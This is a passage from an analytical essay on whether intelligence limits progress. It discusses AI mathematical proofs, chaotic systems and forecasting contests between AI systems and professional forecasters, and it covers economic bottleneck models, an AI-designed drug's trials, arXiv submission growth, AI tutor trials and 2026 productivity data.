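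The Riemann proof illustrates their worry. Alpöge released no readable version, and his attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but may need years to learn why. Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that some mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

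Other proofs have been easier to understand. Experts have worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and one expert called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT result "completely unreadable" (许, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 2026), but within days of the announcement two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs, and a month later there was an elementary one (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

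Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. He has a point, but many people understand parts of that proof, while so far hardly anybody understands any of the 17 million lines.

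The objection is weaker outside mathematics because, in other fields, people often want the answer itself. A patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody knows how it works. But Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries like CRISPR, which give biologists the understanding and control to make further discoveries. If AI produced cures that no one could explain, human researchers would have little to build on and would depend on AI for the next cure as well.

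## The case that many problems are not limited by intelligence

Amodei accepts that things besides intelligence limit progress, but he expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits over time. Four arguments suggest that for many problems it won't. Some systems are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast far ahead. Trained people may already forecast human affairs about as well as the available information allows. Intelligence may have a maximum, and people may be close to it. And many problems persist because people want different things, or because those who know what to do lack the power to do it.

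### Chaotic systems

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, reran part of a weather simulation and typed in 0.506 where the computer had used 0.506127. The new run matched the old one at first, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. The weather is chaotic, like the three bodies in Amodei's example.

Suppose a measurement is off by an amount *e* and the error doubles every day, so that after *t* days it has grown to *e* × 2ᵗ. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, it lasts for

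$$t = \log_2\left(\frac{L}{e}\right) \text{ days}$$

Making measurements ten times more accurate divides *e* by ten, which extends the forecast by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 days. To forecast a month further ahead, meteorologists would need measurements about a billion times more accurate. A perfect forecaster with today's instruments would face the same limit, because the data don't contain the information needed to forecast further.

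The atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added 3.3 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together would add less than 6.6 days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

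Forecasters are often well short of such limits, though, and better methods can still help them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on 97% of the measures its developers tested. Many problems can also be solved without a long forecast. An engineer designing a bridge has to know how strong the wind is likely to get over a century, but doesn't need to know which day the strongest wind will come.

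Chaos can even help someone who can steer, since a small push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA engineers redirected a satellite called ISEE-3 to a comet it wasn't built to visit, using a little spare fuel and several passes of the Moon. They could measure the satellite's path and correct it as they went. Nobody can steer a hurricane this way, and governments can steer an economy only clumsily.

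The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, argues more generally that reasoning fills the space between known facts. In programming and mathematics that space is well behaved, so a better reasoner can fill nearly all of it. But he thinks most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a smarter reasoner soon needs new facts and can't produce them by thinking. This is true but incomplete, because a smarter reasoner can also choose better which facts to collect. The argument is strong for long-range prediction but much weaker where people can measure, act and measure again.

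### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to human affairs, using the idea of irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no predictor could remove with the information available. In a passage from their 2025 essay that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that AI can far outperform people at chess, but that few real tasks are like chess and people are already near the limit of possible performance at many others. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

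A standard way to grade forecasts, the Brier score, separates the two kinds of error. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Let *p* be the best possible estimate, given all the available information, of the chance that a government falls this year. A forecaster who says *q* will score on average

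$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If *p* is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, so a fairly good forecaster has little to gain from better judgement.

More information can still lower the first term. Suppose a private poll would split such cases into two equal groups, one where the government has a 90% chance of falling and one where it has a 50% chance. The irreducible error would then average (0.09 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.17. A forecaster who does more research can therefore beat one with excellent judgement who has read less.

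### The forecasting contests of 2026

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of news events, runs two contests that bear on the prediction. A third comparison, ForecastBench, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It tests AI systems against superforecasters, the unusually accurate people his research identified.

| Contest | Questions | Human side | Result |
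|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | About 50 on current events, including geopolitics | Anyone who enters | AI systems first and second |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | 99 across a wide range of topics | Ten professionals | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points a question |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Events from May to August | Ten professionals | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question |
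| ForecastBench, October 2026 | Data series and prediction markets | Superforecasters, last asked in 2024 | 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI |

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first win for an AI in the Cup. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that there were about fifty questions, which leaves a lot of room for luck. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of people and machines, had already urged caution in 2025, when the best AI came eighth. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) gives his reasons: most contestants are amateurs, some answer only a handful of questions, and the scoring rewards coverage as well as accuracy, which helps AIs because they don't get tired.

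How good a forecasting bot's rank is depends on how many serious competitors it faced. *ai forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who took part most fully, in the bottom half. Winning the Cup therefore means beating about fifty serious rivals. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests, although he works with an AI forecasting company that did well in them.

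FutureEval is a better test because it sets ten professionals against the ten best bots on identical questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, which was far too small to be significant. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten. By comparison, the best bot in the spring finished about 19 points a question above the average bot. Metaculus warned after the spring round that a gap too small to be significant is not the same as a tie, since the true gap could have been several points either way.

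The spring questions also covered far more than geopolitics. Politics, geopolitics and elections were three of the seventeen categories, and typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small.

Only a clear AI lead over trained people on geopolitical questions would falsify Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. The Cup did not test AI against trained people, and FutureEval shows no AI lead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the prediction among those already falsified or about to be, but as originally worded it has survived so far.

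Their explanation for the draw requires both teams to have stopped improving near a limit, and the bots haven't obviously stopped. The bots' score against the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score that keeps rising also passes through equality, so one or two close results can't show whether this one will level off there.

The teams' disagreements are also direct evidence that they had not reached the limit. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities. In the spring round the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams must often have disagreed. When two forecasts differ, their average scores better than the two do on average. If one forecaster says 80% and the other 60%, a forecast of 70% gets a Brier score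 exactly 0.01 better than the average of theirs, whatever happens. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but averaging helps under that one too. So the two teams could have avoided at least some of the error by combining what they knew.

ForecastBench gives the irreducible-error view more support. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that on its scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters and the best AI both score about 69, which is closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the comparison between the two relies on extrapolating from forecasts made in 2024. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market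 price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. This result would be expected if the price combines many traders' knowledge and so leaves little room for improvement.

Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on one of these markets in seven months. If that is true, some prices leave a lot of room for better forecasts. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

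Forecasts about AI are the clearest case of avoidable error. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and it solved one in September. One surprise proves little, but forecasters could have corrected an error that went in the same direction every year.

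If AI does outperform human forecasters, it may be because it has more information rather than better judgment. De Neufville says that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, which is like having the private poll in the example above. Leading human forecasters already use AI for research too, so these contests increasingly compare AI with people who are using it.

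Even excellent forecasts would be only part of solving a problem. Governments considering a policy want to know what would happen if they adopted it, and AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. Conditional forecasts can also mislead. If a bad economy leads voters to elect the opposition, opposition victories will often be followed by a bad economy that the new government didn't cause. The institute plans to study this with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

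### Chollet's ceiling

Chollet doubts that intelligence can keep increasing. In posts from March 2026, he described it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a quantity like height with no upper limit. The ratio is learning efficiency, which is how he defines intelligence, and it is limited because no learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where more polishing eventually makes hardly any difference.

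Intelligence can improve performance in a guessing game only up to a limit. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A player who asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on needs about 500 questions on average. A player who halves the remaining possibilities each time always finds the number within ten questions, roughly a fiftyfold improvement. No strategy can guarantee finding it in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

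A result on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-3, suggests that most people are not close to the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person, although its wider prior knowledge gave it an advantage.

Smith raised a similar possibility a year before Chollet. He remarked that Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person if asked where to get lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant, because there is little more to know. But Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right.

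Some problems require more reasoning from the same information, which a limit on how much a learner can get from experience doesn't restrict. The rules of chess fit on a page, and everything AlphaZero discovered about good play follows from them. Mathematicians had all the facts they needed to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from the day it was posed, 87 years before a machine found one.

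Speed and memory could also keep improving. Chollet agrees that machines will have far more of both, but he thinks people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools. This conclusion seems hasty. If one thinker is fifty times faster than another who is equally good at learning from evidence, the faster one will finish a year's worth of the other's thinking in about a week. People can store information reliably in a notebook, but they still have to read it back a line at a time.

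Smith argues that groups of people have a similar difficulty, because they can share a pattern only if one of them can explain it to the others. A computer can use patterns too complicated to explain. Language models, for example, learned to write natural sentences although linguists never wrote down all the rules. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws" and hopes that AI will find more of them in economics, politics and turbulent air, but this is still speculation. If human affairs had strong laws of this kind, AI forecasters should be well ahead of professional forecasters, and they have only just caught up.

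Smith's simplest reply is that AI systems can be copied. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, while a company can run more AI systems by building another data centre. Many systems working at once could also pick up skills that no one person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because each employee knows different tricks. An AI with sensors throughout a factory could look for such tricks quickly without being cleverer than the staff.

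More minds don't always help, though. In FutureEval's summer round, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points a question worse. The added bots were weaker rather than copies of the best, but in the spring, teams of two to ten good bots all did about equally well.

Even if Chollet is right that learning efficiency will stop improving, the benefits of AI may therefore keep growing, because speed, memory and the number of AI systems can still increase. But this reply changes the tractability claim to the claim that more computing makes problems easier, and computing takes money and electricity.

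### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather discuss power than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge, tools and organisations have changed. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume a more capable AI becomes a more powerful one, since laws, incentives and institutions affect how much power it gets.

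They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with help from AI. This is true almost by definition, since a person can match the AI by copying its answers. But it doesn't tell us how much the person contributes, which in chess is now close to nothing.

In *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people use the word "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. Sometimes they mean mental skill of the kind that tests measure, and sometimes they mean the general ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter do. Someone can start with the first sense, by pointing out that machines are getting much better at mathematics and programming, and end with the second, by concluding that machines will be able to achieve almost anything. But achieving goals also takes materials, machines, money and the cooperation of millions of people. A prime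 minister can usually get more done than a brilliant mathematician because of the office she holds.

Vinding distinguishes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals from intelligence as mental skill. In the first sense, the tractability claim is nearly empty, because it means only that those who are better at achieving goals achieve more of them. In the second sense, the claim could be false, and only evidence about particular problems can support it.

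### Problems without an agreed solution

In 1973 Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, both at Berkeley, described "wicked" problems, where people can't agree on what the problem is and so can't agree on what would solve it. Someone who blames street crime on too few police will want a different solution from someone who blames it on poverty. Planners also can't test their answers safely, because a motorway through a neighbourhood changes it for good. They stop work on a problem when they run out of time or money rather than when they have finished.

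Rittel and Webber contrasted these with "tame" problems, which have a clear goal and a way to tell when someone has reached it. Their examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. Programs have done well at these tasks since DENDRAL and Deep Blue.

Sometimes a group has no best answer for a cleverer adviser to find. Suppose three councillors have to choose between housing, a park and a school for an empty site, and rank them like this:

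| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Housing | Park | School |
| Brown | Park | School | Housing |
| Costa | School | Housing | Park |

Two of the three prefer housing to the park, two prefer the park to the school, and two prefer the school to housing. Whatever the council picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century.

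An ingenious adviser might still suggest a school with flats above it, which all three could prefer. Many political disagreements are also partly about facts. People who argue over a minimum wage often disagree about how many jobs it would eliminate, and better evidence could bring them closer. So intelligence may still help with a wicked problem, though part of the disagreement may remain even after everyone has understood everything.

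Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reach a mixed forecast from a different starting point. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they draw on Herbert Simon, who co-created the General Problem Solver and studied how organisations make decisions. Simon thought that people can't take in the full complexity of the world, so they build institutions that simplify it. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, and a government form reduces a family to a few boxes. Farrell and Shalizi call these simplifications coarse-grainings. Even macaques use them, exchanging signals of submission that let each animal predict who would win a fight without remembering every past fight.

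On this view, a language model is also a coarse-graining, or simplified summary, of an enormous body of text, and AI is a "social technology" like a market or a bureaucracy. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to ease some problems of social organisation, worsen others and create new ones.

All three could happen at once in a benefits office. A model that reads a claimant's whole letter could pick up things that a form leaves out. But Farrell and Shalizi point out that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations, and a model may give no sign that a situation is rare. A claimant with an unusual illness could therefore do worse than before. And if claimants start using AI to write their letters, officials will have the new problem of deciding which letters to believe.

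Farrell and Shalizi's forecast that AI will ease some problems and create others is plausible, but it would be hard to refute, because it would hold even if AI solved a hundred serious problems and created one trivial one. They don't estimate the balance, which is what the tractability claim is about. They also wrote that language models only loosely approximate human reasoning, which looks too dismissive given the mathematical results of 2026, but their points about institutions don't depend on that claim.

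### Persuasion and institution-building

Defenders of the tractability claim can reply that people gain power partly through mental skill. The skills used to win elections, raise money and found organisations come from the brain as much as mathematical skill does, a point Yudkowsky has made for many years. If AI improves at these skills too, mental skill and the ability to achieve goals are less distinct than Vinding suggests.

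In 2024 Thomas Costello and his colleagues reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Costello's experiment doesn't test that prediction, because giving up a false belief isn't against a person's interests.

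Better negotiators could also prevent some conflicts. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a war over territory worth 100, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gives each side more than 40. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why countries ever fight if such bargains exist. One of his answers was that each side hides or exaggerates its strength, so the other can't tell what it would accept. An intelligent mediator might well help with this problem.

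His other main answer was that countries can't always trust each other to keep an agreement. If one country will be much stronger in ten years, it may demand more then, and its rival may prefer to fight now. Finding the right division is easy in this case, and finding it faster wouldn't help. People have sometimes solved such problems by building institutions, such as weapons inspections and international courts, which supports the view that institution-building is a skill. But an institution works only if people accept its authority, and they usually decide whether to accept it by watching how it behaves over many years.

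Persuasion can also produce agreement on a wicked problem without solving it. A machine that was persuasive enough could end the councillors' deadlock by talking two of them into wanting a park. Most people would say it had helped if it did this by telling them something true and relevant. But if it could have talked them into a car park just as easily, they would agree without having solved the problem they started with.

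## What cheap machine thinking has changed so far in science and the economy

AI systems can now do in hours much of the thinking that drug companies, laboratories and schools used to pay people to do. If other things limit the results, AI should make some stages of the work much faster but change the outcome much less. By the end of 2026, some evidence on this had come from a drug trial, a surge in scientific papers, three experiments with AI tutors and American economic statistics.

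### The bottleneck model

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, development would still take six years, making it about 1.67 times as fast. A smarter AI couldn't speed this up further without shortening the trials.

The benefit shrinks well before that point. An AI that halves the four years of other work saves two years. Halving what remains saves one year, and halving it again saves six months. Each step may be an equal technical achievement, but patients gain less each time.

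This calculation covers only time. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If AI picked candidates well enough to raise the success rate to two in ten, it would double the number of new drugs without shortening any trials.

Economists use a version of the model in which one input can partly replace another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so. It is zero for left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs, and infinite for two brands of the same nail. Suppose that output *Y* depends equally on thinking *T* and hands-on work *H*, with an elasticity of one half. Then

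$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2T} + \frac{1}{2H}}$$

With one unit of each, output is 1. Doubling the thinking raises output by a third, and ten times as much thinking raises it by 82%. Unlimited thinking would only double output, because the first fraction falls to zero while the second stays at one half.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI, starting from an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries that improve quickly tend to lose share of the economy to those that improve slowly. Farms produce far more food than they did a century ago, but food has become so cheap that people in rich countries spend most of their money on other things. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

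In one economic model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until people do almost nothing. Even then, the economy grows steadily rather than explosively. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them have become the scarce ones.

### How much the whole economy could gain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and estimate how much they hold back the American economy. If machines could do some of today's work in unlimited amounts, and that work accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output would be multiplied by

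$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When both *s* and σ are one half, this gives the doubling in the example above. The table shows the increase in output for two kinds of work.

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What software does now | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
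| All work that people do by thinking | One third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use an elasticity of 0.3, which gives the smallest gains in the table. At 1 or more the gain would be infinite, so the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

Their calculation also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would rise from 19% to about 48% if everyone who now thinks for a living moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, since a tax lawyer who loses their job would need time to retrain as an electrician.

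To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti had to estimate how much work American firms had automated each year since 1950. No official statistic records this, so they asked ChatGPT, an approach they admit was "heroic". They concluded that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

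In one forecast, AI continues the pattern of past automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). One reason, given in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. AI agents already make some of these decisions, so this constraint may not last.

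Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and people who work in AI. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and traces much of the gap to how general-purpose AI will be. The unity claim matters here because a system that could learn any job would remove weak links in many industries at once, while specialised systems would have to remove them one at a time.

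### A drug trial at "the speed of traffic"

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company identified the drug candidate in only 18 months, according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

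The next stages took much longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that in a trial of 71 patients, the 18 who took the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start. This is encouraging, but 18 people are too few to show that the drug works. On September 9, 2026, the company announced that it had given the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before applying for approval.

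*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the trial as surprisingly traditional. It needs 320 patients, who will each take the drug or a placebo for a year. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once AI has produced a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company expects to finish enrolling patients in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

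Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the whole programme would take nearly eleven years. If AI had found the molecule in an afternoon instead of 18 months, patients' wait for the drug would be only about a seventh shorter.

Recruiting patients is one of the slowest steps. The company expects to need about 50 sites. To enrol 320 people in 26 months, each site has to find roughly one patient every four months. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable people, though they would still have to agree to take part.

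A better drug would also shorten the trial, as Amodei expects. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked twice as well could be tested on about 80 patients. At the same pace, Insilico could enrol them in under seven months and finish the trial in about 19 months instead of 38. Regulators might still ask for more patients, because small trials can miss rare side effects, and each patient would still need a year of treatment. Intelligence can therefore shorten a trial, but mainly by improving the drug beforehand.

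### More papers than anyone can check

Scientists use arXiv, a free online server, to share papers before journals publish them. Its moderators check that each submission is genuine research in the right subject. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

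Submissions to the preprint server rose to 42,152 in October despite a cap of two papers per author, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers, so it doesn't limit the number of new submitters.

AI has made it much less work to write a paper, but the moderators who screen papers have no more time than before. If twice as many papers arrive and moderators work the same hours, each paper gets half as much of their time. Moderators could let AI do more of the checking, but the experimental sciences have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, because a computer can't tell from a paper whether the experiment really happened.

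The number of papers is also a poor measure of how many different questions scientists are answering. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But when the team mapped the papers by topic, those that used AI covered a range about 5% narrower.

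The personal advantage is probably smaller than those figures, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt any new tool. Their early adoption doesn't explain the narrowing as easily. Hao and his colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Most of the papers predate today's AI agents and used AI to analyse data, so agents that can collect their own evidence may have a different effect. If the pattern continues, though, AI will speed up work on well-studied problems and leave neglected ones further behind.

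### Three trials of AI tutors

In 2026, researchers reported three randomised trials of AI in teaching, with results ranging from clear gains to lower grades. Teaching seems like a job that cheap AI should transform, because a patient private tutor helps most children and few families can afford one.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons in which pupils used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, though the stronger pupils gained most.

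In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and they made small gains, similar to those the website had produced without one.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves, though grades also depend on how each instructor marks.

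The trials used different tutors with students of different ages, so they can't show why the results differed. But none of the results suggests that the tutors were too weak at mathematics. In Tennessee, pupils were seldom willing to click on the tutor, and a more capable model would have been used just as little. In Sierra Leone, a teacher made sure that pupils used theirs.

### Productivity and jobs

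American output per hour of work rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is unreliable. Over the whole year, output per hour rose 2.4%, revised up from the figure in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

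Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. An hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would have at the slower rate. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the speedup. The faster rate is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year.

These figures leave out some of what AI does. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to measured output, and neither would better medical advice from a free chatbot. But the figures would show any large change in how much companies produce per paid hour of work.

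The job figures show no dramatic change either. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell, to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes this to a shrinking labour force, which lost about 178,000 people in a month and a million in a year. One economist he quotes concluded that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. The labour force also shrinks when people give up looking for work, so low unemployment doesn't prove that AI has displaced nobody. But if AI had replaced workers on a large scale, unemployment would almost certainly be higher than 4%.

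According to Rainey, AI investment also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Much of AI's effect on the economy so far may therefore come from building data centres rather than from problems AI has solved.

### Smith's three routes to larger gains

Noah Smith accepts that little has changed yet. In a July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, he quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged" and blames bottlenecks such as government. He also notes that there are slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago. But he describes three ways AI could still bring very large gains, even if it never becomes much smarter than people.

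Companies can copy AI workers by building more data centres, which Smith compares to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. According to the bottleneck model, even an unlimited supply of thinkers would soon be held back by a shortage of physical labour. Smith's answer is robots, which better batteries have made more practical. A robot the size of an ant could take its instructions from a data centre the size of a football field. Robots would remove the labour bottleneck, but somebody has to build each one, so they can't multiply as quickly as software.

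AI might also capture unwritten know-how, like that of the mirror-makers at Zeiss. Chinese companies dominate the refining of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, partly because their staff have spent four decades learning small tricks of chemistry. Smith imagines rivals giving their workers cameras and sensor gloves so that AI can analyze their work and suggest hundreds of small experiments. Lagging firms could then catch up quickly, but companies might invest less in new methods that competitors could easily learn.

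This is probably his strongest suggestion, because it would improve the hands-on work that limits output. No one has tested it in a trial yet, and a chemical reaction in a refinery takes the same time whether a person or an AI proposed it. The benefit would depend largely on how many of the experiments AI could make unnecessary.

Smith's remaining route is through cloud laws, patterns too complicated for people to explain. He hopes AI will find them in economics, politics and plasma, the electrically charged gas inside fusion reactors. AlphaFold and GenCast arguably use such patterns already, since nobody can write down in a few equations what either has learned about proteins or weather. Economies may be less promising because each country has only one economic history, whereas AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand known protein structures. People also change their behavior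 in response to forecasts.

### A lag or a limit?

Electricity is the usual example of why AI's economic gains may take time. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged factories around the flow of work.

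A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures may be making the same mistake. If so, the modest figures of 2026 mean little, because ChatGPT is only four years old. But people remember electricity because it succeeded. Supersonic airliners also started slowly, and they never became common. Anyone who expects AI to follow the same path as electricity should say how long the wait could be, as Amodei does.

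National growth figures won't settle the question soon. Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always have to do 3% of tasks. When they assumed that automation continues as in the past, average incomes in the two futures were indistinguishable for 75 years.

If drug companies published how long each stage of a programme took, the records could show much sooner whether the problem is a lag or a limit. If it is a lag, recruitment and approval should also get faster as companies and regulators reorganise. If it is a limit, discovery will keep getting shorter while trials take up a growing share of the total time.

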